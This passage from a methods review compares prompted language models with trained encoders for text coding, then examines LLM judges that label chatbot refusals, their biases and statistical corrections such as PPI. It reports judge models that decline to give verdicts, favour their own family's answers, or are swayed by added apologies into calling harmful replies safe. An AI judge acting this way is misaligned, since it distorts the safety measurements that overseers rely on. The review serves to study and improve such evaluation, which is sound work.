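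Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on all five tasks, often only slightly ahead of GPT-4-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo was worse than the newer models but still beat the students significantly on every task except identifying the critic. The better half of the students were about as accurate as GPT-3.5-turbo but less accurate than the newer models.

Bermejo and colleagues ordered the tasks from simplest to most complex, but agreement between the experts does not follow that order. Two experts gave the same answer on 84% of the lists of municipalities, 82% of the counts and 91% of the judgements about criticism. When identifying the critic and the target, they agreed on 84% of all articles but only 73% of those that contained criticism. Scoring on these last two tasks was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it matched any of several valid labels.

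The articles averaged 508 words. On the longest tenth, which had more than about 890 words, models and students both did worse at every task except listing municipalities. The models often did better on these long articles than the students did on shorter ones.

Bermejo and colleagues did not test an encoder. BERT and RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average article in this study is longer, so a researcher would have to truncate the articles, split them or use a newer encoder that accepts longer texts.

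Recognising sarcasm also requires outside knowledge when nothing in the wording gives it away. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. In one post, the writer claims to be deeply impressed by a trial in which two minutes of mindfulness before an exam raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100. A reader who knows how small that effect is will recognise the praise as mockery. Only 11 of the 59 models did, and the rest labelled the post "genuine praise".

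The best inexpensive models of September 2025 matched 97% or more of the reference labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% on the half of the posts that was balanced across five categories. Haman concludes that earlier studies based on GPT-3.5 Turbo may no longer show how well models interpret text.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores of 97% and above are weak evidence of how well the models agree with people. The reference labels came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept only posts on which all three agreed, then checked the labels himself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the posts. Google's smaller models took the top four places, perhaps partly because they resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haman did not test an encoder either.

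### Model size, examples and prompt style

The choice of prompted model can matter as much as the choice between prompting and training. In Haman's results, accuracy depends strongly on model size within two families of open-weight models. The last column covers 500 sarcastic posts that Haman selected because GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified them.

| Model | Weights (billions) | F1 on balanced posts | Hard sarcastic posts recognised |
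|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.87 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 0.98 | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.74 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.88 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.98 | 93% |

However, size does not reliably predict accuracy across model families. One version of Mistral 7B detected 70% of the hard sarcastic posts, while the slightly larger Ministral 8B, from the same company, detected 2%.

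McLaren and colleagues found a less regular pattern on political texts. They tested six open-weight models with 20 to 72 billion weights on four tasks:

- how strongly speakers in the EU Council approve of a proposal, from 1 to 5;
- whether sentences in European Parliament speeches mention environmental impacts and, if so, how specific and how close they make them seem;
- whether news about the US economy is positive or negative;
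- which of eight topics a New Zealand parliamentary speech is about.

A different model came first on each task. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six models, tied with Qwen 3 for the best average. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each have at least 70 billion weights, had the worst averages. They were also the oldest, so a model's generation may matter more than its size.

Within the DeepSeek R1 family, the version with 8 billion weights beat several larger ones. McLaren and colleagues looked into this and found that, despite the shared name, DeepSeek had built the 8-billion version on a Llama model and most of the others on Qwen models.

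Labelled examples in the prompt did not reliably help. They raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the environmental task from about 0.39 to 0.68, but lowered the average scores of the two best models, by about 0.04 for GPT OSS and about 0.03 for Qwen 3. Bermejo and colleagues saw no systematic improvement when they added clarifications and two examples of criticism to their prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo.

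The effects of prompt style were just as unpredictable. McLaren and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting and a persona prompt telling the model it is an expert political scientist. On the environmental task, chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while the persona lowered it to 0.23. On economic news, chain-of-thought lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may have led the model to change correct first answers.

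Some of these swings may come from small samples. Only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences in the environmental task mentioned an impact, and about 45 of those were specific enough for coders to judge how close it seemed. Changing a few labels can therefore move the score a lot. The economic news task had 420 texts, so a fall of 0.24 there is unlikely to be due to chance.

McLaren and colleagues recommend first comparing several models on a few hundred human-labelled texts, then testing examples, and trying different prompt styles only if the results are still unsatisfactory. The average scores of their six models differed by more than 0.15. This is larger than many of the gaps between encoders and prompted models, so an encoder that beats one prompted model might still have lost to another.

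### How the results fit together

The table relates these findings to the five kinds of complexity. The last column applies to researchers who have at least a few hundred labelled texts, since training an encoder is rarely an option with fewer.

| What makes the task complex | Example label | Main evidence | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many classes | "Immigration" | Encoders beat most prompted models on 17 and 22 topics (Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues), but GPT-4o coped well with 20 plainly named policies (Wang and colleagues) | A prompted model if the names are plain, otherwise an encoder |
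| Long texts | "Municipal government criticised" | Models did worse on long articles but still often beat students (Bermejo and colleagues), with no encoder in the test | A prompted model |
| Knowledge of the world | "Opposition councillor" | Large language models did best on tasks that need outside knowledge (Zhang and colleagues) | A prompted model |
| Categories defined by the researcher | "Proximate" | Small models relied on label names over definitions (Halterman and Keith) | An encoder |
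| Subjective judgement | "Annoyance" | Trained models were far ahead on emotions in 2023 (Kocoń and colleagues), and examples helped Llama on some datasets (Meinert and Koufakou) | An encoder if the aim is to reproduce particular annotators' labels |

Many tasks are complex in more than one way. Applying the label "opposition councillor" requires knowledge of Spanish politics, but the researchers also had to decide how to label councillors who criticise their own party. On such tasks the advantages of the two tools may cancel out, and researchers can only find out which is better by testing both on labelled texts.

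### A comparison that would settle the point

Most of these studies either gave one type of model an advantage or left one out. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues gave their encoders thousands of labelled texts and the prompted models none, and neither Haman nor Bermejo and colleagues tested an encoder. Šuppa and Kopčan came closest to a fair comparison because they gave every method the same labelled texts, but they used published datasets.

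A decisive comparison would use current models and new texts with unpublished labels. Each method would get the same labelled examples, perhaps 100, then 500, then 2,000. Researchers would train the encoder on these examples and, for the prompted model, use them to clarify the codebook, choose a prompt and supply examples. They would then score both methods on texts not used in either process.

Researchers could also vary one kind of complexity at a time. The coding scheme for the New Zealand speeches has 44 detailed topics that combine into eight broad ones, so a new set of speeches coded the same way could be used to compare short and long topic lists on identical texts. Shortening articles to their opening paragraphs would test the effect of length, provided the correct label stayed the same. Replacing politicians' names with invented ones would make outside knowledge much less useful,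 and replacing label names with neutral codes would force a prompted model to use the definitions.

For subjective labels, the researchers would need one group of annotators to label the training examples and another to label the test texts. If the encoder's lead disappeared on the second group's labels, that would mean the encoder had mostly learned the first group's labeling habits.

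## Models as judges of other models' replies

Researchers classifying chatbot replies again have to choose between prompting a general model and training one on labelled examples. In judging whether a reply refuses or complies, a trained model with 7 billion parameters agrees with people about as well as GPT-4o does, but only if its training labels follow the project's definitions of refusal and compliance.

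### From preferences to yes-or-no labels

LLM judges became popular after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They also published about 3,000 votes by 58 people on which of two chatbots answered better. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter on 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%. Other benchmarks soon adopted the method, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented commercial deployments.

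If a judge model labels each reply yes or no for compliance, the labels directly give the rate at which a chatbot complies, and a written definition of compliance lets researchers identify wrong labels. Preferences don't give this rate. If two chatbots both refuse to write a phishing email, a judge can still prefer one refusal, but that doesn't show how often either chatbot complies. Scores out of ten are only slightly better, because someone has to decide which scores count as compliance.

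How well a judge agrees with human preferences is also a poor guide to how accurately it identifies correct answers. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. People often disagree about which answer they prefer, so even an excellent judge can't match their preferences closely, and good and mediocre judges get similar scores.

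### SORRY-Bench's comparison of judges

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has the most thorough comparison for refusals. The team collected 440 requests that a chatbot might be expected to refuse, on 44 topics from fraud to legal advice. For each request they gathered 16 chatbot replies, eight to the plain request and eight to altered versions, such as translations or encoded text. Six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 replies by hand and found that 30.4% complied. The team used 2,640 of the labels for training and 4,400 for testing.

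Under their definition, a reply complies if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, so the label is broader than the ordinary word. It includes a reply that begins "Sure, here is my response" but offers nothing useful, and the nonsense that some chatbots produce when given an encoded request.

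The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels and, in brackets, the approximate time in seconds for one pass over the benchmark.

| Judge | Instructions only | Chain-of-thought | Labelled examples in prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 (260) | 0.75 (1,200) | 0.80 (270) | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.53 (165) | 0.40 (890) | 0.61 (190) | 0.84 (112) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 (100) | 0.32 (167) | 0.74 (270) | 0.83 (52) |
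| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 (12) | −0.51 (20) | 0.01 (58) | 0.81 (10) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 (18) | 0.60 (27) | 0.14 (67) | 0.81 (11) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 (22) | 0.43 (33) | −0.55 (103) | 0.81 (14) |
| BERT | – | – | – | 0.75 (4) |

Every large language model that was fine-tuned reached a kappa of at least 0.81, however poorly it had scored before. BERT took about four seconds and came within 0.04 of the score GPT-4o achieved with instructions only. Changing the prompt was much less reliable. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered kappa for five of the six models. Labelled examples raised it slightly or moderately for the two OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B, but lowered it sharply for all three small models. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, so new projects can't use them, but they can still fine-tune a small open-weight model.

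Ready-made safety classifiers, which were trained on other people's labels, did much worse. WildGuard reached 0.61, the HarmBench classifier 0.53, Llama Guard 2 0.39 and MD-Judge 0.36. The last two did about as well as keyword matching (0.37), which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and takes almost no time. BERT is much smaller than any of these classifiers, but it was trained on labels that followed the right definition.

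The design favours the trained judges in one respect, because they were trained on other replies to the same 440 requests used in the test.

### When the judge refuses to judge

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B have scores well below zero in the table, which is worse than chance. Both reacted to the harmful request quoted in their prompt and declined to give a verdict, and Xie and colleagues counted each missing verdict as a disagreement. If that means recording the opposite of the human label, a judge that never gave a verdict would score about −0.73.

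So the negative scores reflect the judges' own safety training more than an inability to recognise refusals. A version of Gemma 7B without that training scored 0.64 when given labelled examples, and both models reached 0.81 after fine-tuning.

Current models can also fail to label some replies. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given 170 replies to judge, but content-policy blocks left 30 of them without a valid label. *MUSE* leaves those 30 out of its comparison with human labels. Blocked replies are probably more harmful than average, so a study that drops them may report too little harmful compliance. It would be safer to have people label the blocked replies and to report how many there were.

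### Replies from newer chatbots

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested three judges on 200 replies from 32 models. One of the three judges was SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Two people labelled every reply, with a kappa of 0.81 between them, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Judge | Kappa | Refusals recognised (of 94) | Compliant replies recognised (of 106) | Compliance rate the judge would report |
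|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.88 | 84 | 104 | 57% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 0.80 | 87 | 93 | 50% |
| Keyword matching | 0.54 | 53 | 102 | 71.5% |

The trained judge's kappa was almost the same as before, even though the requests were not from SORRY-Bench. This largely removes the concern about familiar requests. GPT-4o did better, but only by eight replies out of 200.

The trained judge does slightly better in the last column, which is calculated from the other counts. The true compliance rate was 53%. The trained judge made more mistakes than GPT-4o, but its mistakes were split more evenly between the two labels, so more of them cancelled out. Quan and colleagues had about 20,000 replies to label and chose the trained judge because it ran on their own hardware at negligible cost.

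Keyword matching missed 41 refusals, most of them worded indirectly and matching none of its 31 phrases. A similar detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) made the opposite error, labelling under 1% of replies as unsafe and missing most of the unsafe ones.

Prompted judges in other recent work have done about as well as GPT-4o did here, though on small samples. *Single Canonical Prompts* reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and a human annotator on whether a reply complied unsafely (185 replies), and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports 0.86 on whether a chatbot had complied (100 replies). However, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a compressed version of GLM-4.7 Flash on 54 replies and found that it did little better on most labels than always giving the most common answer.

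Trained judges also have limits. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes an existing refusal detector that flagged fewer refusals in African languages than the project's own detector did. The existing detector was not trained for those languages, and it read only the first 512 tokens of its input, so it could miss anything later in a long reply.

### Agreement between judges

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), the largest recent audit, had two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, each label more than 7 million replies as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges agreed closely on whether chatbots wrongly refused harmless requests (kappa 0.85), and their wrongful refusal rates for different chatbots correlated at 0.99. Their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with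 the Qwen judge.

Most of the disagreement was over replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help. The correlation may also have been low partly because harmful compliance was rare. Many chatbots had rates close to zero, so a few labels could change their ranking.

One of the researchers hand-checked 50 replies on which the Llama and Qwen judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The researcher must therefore have counted both judges as right on at least 38 replies, perhaps because the check treated a refusal and a harmless answer as equivalent. This makes the check weak evidence about which judge to trust.

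The wording of the prompt can affect a judge's agreement with human labels as much as the choice of model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B with two prompts. The lenient prompt counted a reply as compliant even if it refused first and then offered generic suggestions, while the other was stricter. Human evaluators labelled replies to harmless questions by the strict criteria. Against those labels, the strict prompt reached a kappa of 0.81, the lenient prompt 0.48, and WildGuard, a different model, 0.60. The lenient prompt had scored 98% on 120 replies in an earlier check, but it agreed less with these labels because it defined compliance differently.

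People also find partial answers hard to classify. In *MUSE*, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 when partial compliance counted as compliance, but only 0.56 when only full compliance counted. GPT-5.2's kappas with human labels were 0.57 and 0.61, respectively. A better judge can't remove that uncertainty unless the researchers first decide how to classify partial answers.

Judges can disagree on individual replies without changing a study's conclusion. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared a trained judge with three others, which agreed with its compliance labels on 85% to 91% of 467 replies. The compliance rate of the system under test was between 2.0% and 2.8% with all four judges.

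*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three prompted open-weight models to judge about 280,000 replies across fifteen benchmarks that covered more than refusals. All three gave the same verdict on only about 22% of the replies, and pairs of them agreed 36% to 53% of the time. The study took the majority verdict, but a majority may mean little when judges agree this rarely, so the votes need checking against human labels.

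### Apologies, length and formatting

A judge may agree with human raters on an ordinary sample because it relies on a surface feature that usually accompanies the right label. For example, refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge that treats every apology as a sign that the reply is safe will usually be right.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 model judges on chatbot replies to 576 safety-related prompts. One prompt asked for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the chatbot wrote them. The researchers made a copy of each reply that began with an extra sentence apologising and declining to respond. They then asked the judges which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie, because the harmful content had not changed.

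Given two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added, GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the apologetic copy (the share of wins minus the share of losses). The net preference was 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology. The effect was weaker in a more realistic test, which compared replies from two different chatbots and added the apology to one of them. There, the apology changed the win rate by at most 15 points. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently more robust.

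These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they compared replies instead of labelling them one at a time. The test is still directly relevant to refusal labels, because SORRY-Bench's definition specifically addresses replies that apologise and then comply.

An early concern was that judges favor longer answers. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, changed the length or formatting of answers while trying to keep their content the same, and found strong effects in some of the same models. In the table, +1 means the judge always preferred the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it never did.

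| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for headings, lists and other markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies' results probably differ because ordinary answers vary in quality as well as length, which can hide a preference that appears when only the length changes. Soumik's length figures come from only 50 pairs per judge. The preference for formatting is too strong to be explained only by formatted answers being better. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

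Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that rewording a reply to make it longer changed win rates in safety comparisons by less than 2.5 points. For refusal labels, it is therefore more urgent to test the effect of an apology than the effect of length.

### Order

The order of replies affects only judges that compare them, so a project that labels one reply at a time avoids the problem. When a judge does compare replies, the size of the effect depends on the judge and the test. Norman and colleagues measured how much the first reply's share of wins differed from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also highly repeatable, so running it again would not have revealed the bias.

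Soumik found almost no order effect in five judges, but tested them on pairs of identical replies, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, the order effect for Claude 3 Haiku was 11% on identical replies and 29% on different ones.

The worst recent figures for position bias come from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), which tested four older families of open-weight models. When the two answers swapped places, the judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would reverse only about half, so the judges must have been following position to some extent. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the bias but also discards any real preference on those pairs.

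### Favouring one's own family

Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that judges favour their own answers, but couldn't rule out that those answers were better. Awuni and colleagues dealt with this by holding the answering model fixed and changing the judge. If P(j, f) is the average support that judge j gives to answers from family f, the favouritism of family f is

P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over judges from other families

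The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 of the available support, 7.6 percentage points more than the 0.544 they received from the other judges. Yi, a weaker family, showed the same difference, with 0.497 from its own judge and 0.421 from the others. A simpler method, which compares how one judge scores different families, would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, which may explain much of the effect.

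Yes-or-no labels reduce judges' favouritism towards their own answers but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failing answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

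On computer code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but this is a ratio between small error rates, since it judged 97% of the code tests correctly. GPT-5 may misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing code and when judging it, which would produce the same pattern without any preference for its own style. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points out of 100 relative to a panel of five models, while Llama 4 Maverick scored its own replies more harshly than those of others. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced favouritism on the instruction-following task but did not eliminate it.

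Models can favour their own replies when they act as judges, even if the authorship is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of favouritism among its judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone.

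When a judge labels refusals, family bias would lower the rate of harmful compliance it reports for models from its own family. The Llama judge's low figure for Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this, but a judge that is lenient with every chatbot would also produce a low figure.

### What would settle the choice

None of these studies compares one of the strongest current models with a judge trained on the same definition. Researchers could do this by repeating SORRY-Bench's comparison with replies from current chatbots. They would first decide how to label partial answers, then have at least two people label each reply. No request should appear in both the training set and the test set. The general-purpose model would get the full definition in its prompt, and the small trained judge would learn from the labels in the training set.

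Both judges must see everything that the label depends on. A reply such as "Yes, that would work" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the request, and sometimes on earlier turns of the conversation. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how well three judges found claims that a source does not support. Their balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source, barely above chance, and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source.

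Researchers who use a model to judge whether chatbots complied with or refused requests should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot separately, because a judge that is lenient towards one model family can distort a ranking even if its average accuracy is high. They should also test the judge on altered copies of the replies, with an apology added before compliant replies, "Sure, here is my response" added before refusals, and the formatting removed. The correct label stays the same, so researchers don't have to label the copies, and if the verdict changes, the judge was wrong about one of the two versions.

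Quan and colleagues could rule out keyword matching with a sample of 200 replies, but they could not tell whether GPT-4o, at 94% accuracy, was better than the trained judge, at 90%. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take roughly 700 labelled replies, or fewer if the two judges tend to get the same replies wrong. A team that can't label that many could reasonably choose the cheaper judge.

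## Correcting conclusions for labelling errors

Any judge or classifier will get some labels wrong. High agreement with people, which researchers usually report in defence of the labels, is not enough to justify conclusions drawn from them, because the errors may still be mostly in one direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 90% agreement can put a chatbot's score up to ten points too high or too low. It could therefore rank two chatbots wrongly even if their true scores were almost 20 points apart.

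A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking of models. This happens if the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge got wrong, where it marks correct answers as mistakes, so the best model receives the lowest score.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of the texts, use it to estimate the errors, and correct the final result.

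### Working back from the reported rate

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the rate that a judge reports. With t for the true rate, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity, it reads

p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true rate of 20% appears as 42% and a true rate of 90% appears as 84%. The measured rate is correct only when the true rate is 75%. Epidemiologists have used the second formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

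In practice, q₁ and q₀ are themselves estimates from a calibration sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If the judge labels n replies, and people have labelled m₁ true positives and m₀ true negatives for calibration, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

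The first term in the numerator comes from the limited number of judge labels, the second from the estimate of specificity, and the third from the estimate of sensitivity. A weak judge makes the denominator smaller, which increases the contribution of all three.

Suppose the judge above labels 1,000 replies, giving an uncorrected rate of 42%, and the calibration sample has 100 replies of each kind. An ordinary confidence interval would run from 39% to 45%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, runs from about 5% to 32%. Even with unlimited judge labels, it would still run from 6% to 31%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample.

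The recommended approach is to run a small pilot to find out which kind of error matters more, then label more replies of the relevant kind. Here that means labelling about 141 negatives and 59 positives, which narrows the interval from 27 points to 24.

Even so, the team would have done better to ignore the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen replies, which would have given an interval of about 20% plus or minus 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for a judge to be worth using. At 90%, the judge helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

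The formula is more useful when a team calibrates a judge once and then applies it to new batches with different true rates. This works as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not if the new replies are longer or written in a different style. The formula is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the divisor is then close to zero. It can also give impossible answers. If the measured rate for the judge above were 25%, the corrected rate would be −8%, which Lee and colleagues would record as zero.

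A comparison between groups needs a separate correction for each group. In the earlier example of two political parties, the model's sensitivity was 75% for the first party's supporters and 98% for the second's, which made the second party wrongly look more hostile. Correcting both reported rates with the model's overall sensitivity of 86% gives 26% for the first party and 30% for the second, so the error remains. Correcting each party's rate with its own sensitivity recovers the true rates of 30% and 26%.

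### A judge with one-sided errors

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini to identify unsafe replies. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without seeing its verdicts, then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini matched their labels on 93% of the replies, more than any of the three other judges they tried. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, matched on 82%. But 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were unsafe replies that it labelled safe.

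| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe (100 replies) | 99 | 1 |
| Judge: safe (100 replies) | 13 | 87 |

The researchers had deliberately drawn 100 replies of each judged label. In real use the judge may call far more replies safe, and its errors are concentrated there. Suppose it reports that 10% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. If the error shares in the table held, the true rate would be

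0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%

So a judge with 93% agreement in this sample would have missed more than half of the unsafe replies. The 13% is also uncertain. Allowing for chance in a sample of 100, the true rate could be from about 17% to 29%.

The formula from the previous section needs sensitivity and specificity estimated from a random sample, or from separate samples of truly unsafe and truly safe replies. The sample in this table was drawn by the judge's own labels, which made its misses look rarer than they would be at a reported rate of 10%, so the table's sensitivity and specificity shouldn't be used in the formula. In the sample, the judge caught 99 of 112 unsafe replies (88%) and cleared 87 of 88 safe ones (99%). With these figures, the formula would leave a reported rate of 10% at about 10%.

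An increase from 10% to 22% is too large for Kumar, Smith and Yadav to describe their harmful response rates as mild underestimates. The error shares may not hold for every chatbot, because the sample mixed replies from models with and without safety training. A well-trained model probably has fewer unsafe replies among those judged safe.

They also argue that the judge's leniency makes their method's advantage look smaller than it is. That follows if the judge misses the same share of unsafe replies from every model. But if the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong is the same for every model, the true advantage is smaller than the reported one. A separate human-labelled sample for each model would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

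### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method introduced in 2023, estimates the model's average error directly, without using its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a team wants to know what share of 10,000 posts is hostile.

1. The model labels all 10,000 posts.
2. The team draws 200 posts at random, and people label them.
3. In this sample, the model marks 62 posts as hostile and the people mark 50. (They disagree on 20 posts: 16 that only the model calls hostile and 4 that only the people do.) The model is therefore 12/200, or 6 percentage points, too high on average.
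4. The model marks 30% of the other 9,800 posts as hostile. Subtracting 6 points gives an estimate of 24%.

If N is the number of posts with only a model label and n the number that people also labelled, the variance of this estimate is

Var(model label)/N + Var(human label − model label)/n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is small if the model rarely disagrees with people. If the model is poor, the second term can be larger than the variance from the human labels alone, and PPI then makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by taking a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the human-only estimate. The best weight on the PPI estimate is

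λ = Cov(human label, model label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(model label)]

In the example it is about 0.70. A useless model would get a weight near zero.

| Method | Estimated share of hostile posts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 30.0% | ±0.9 |
| 200 human labels only | 25.0% | ±6.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 23.8% | ±5.2 |
| PPI | 24.0% | ±4.4 |
| PPI++ | 24.3% | ±3.9 |

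The uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin leaves out the model's bias. Taking the bias into account widens the interval, which helps explain why the corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested missed more real effects than uncorrected labels did.

With the best weight and a very large number of model labels, the variance becomes

(1 − r²) × Var(human label)/n

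where r is the correlation between the human and model labels. In other words, n human labels do the work of n/(1 − r²). In the example, r² is 0.58, so the 200 human labels would be worth about 476 with unlimited model labels. With 9,800, they are worth about 463.

PPI requires the human-labelled posts to be a random sample of the posts the team wants to describe. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates are wrong when the true rate differs between the labelled posts and the rest. Their judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. On a calibration set where half the replies are positive, it marks 60% of them as positive, so PPI subtracts 10 points. On a new batch with a true rate of 20%, the judge marks 42% as positive and PPI gives 32%, while the sensitivity and specificity formula gives the correct 20%. PPI is therefore the better choice when people label a random part of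 the actual data, and the older formula is safer when a team has to reuse an earlier calibration set.

### Why false findings can peak at high agreement

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) adapted PPI to nine common significance tests and released them in evalstats, a free Python package. Arawjo also simulated uncorrected comparisons in which a biased judge scores groups whose true scores do not differ.

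On five-point rating scales, false findings were most common when weighted kappa and similar measures were around 0.80 to 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect agreement. The rate of false findings fell to the normal 5% only when these measures were above 0.99. On continuous scores, false findings became more common as the correlation with human scores rose. With yes-or-no labels, they became less common as Cohen's kappa rose, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

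This is probably because random errors hide a judge's bias as well as real differences. Suppose a judge scores two groups of 100 essays each, whose true scores have the same average and a standard deviation of one point. It gives every essay its true score, plus an extra half point for essays in the second group. Its scores correlate with the true ones at 0.97, and a standard test will find a false difference about 94% of the time. If the judge also makes random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the correlation drops to 0.44, but the false-positive rate also drops, to about 35%. Agreement therefore can't rule out a bias that matters unless it is nearly perfect.

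Arawjo's corrected tests kept false positives close to 5% in these simulations, as long as the human-labelled items were a random sample. From the results come some rules of thumb:

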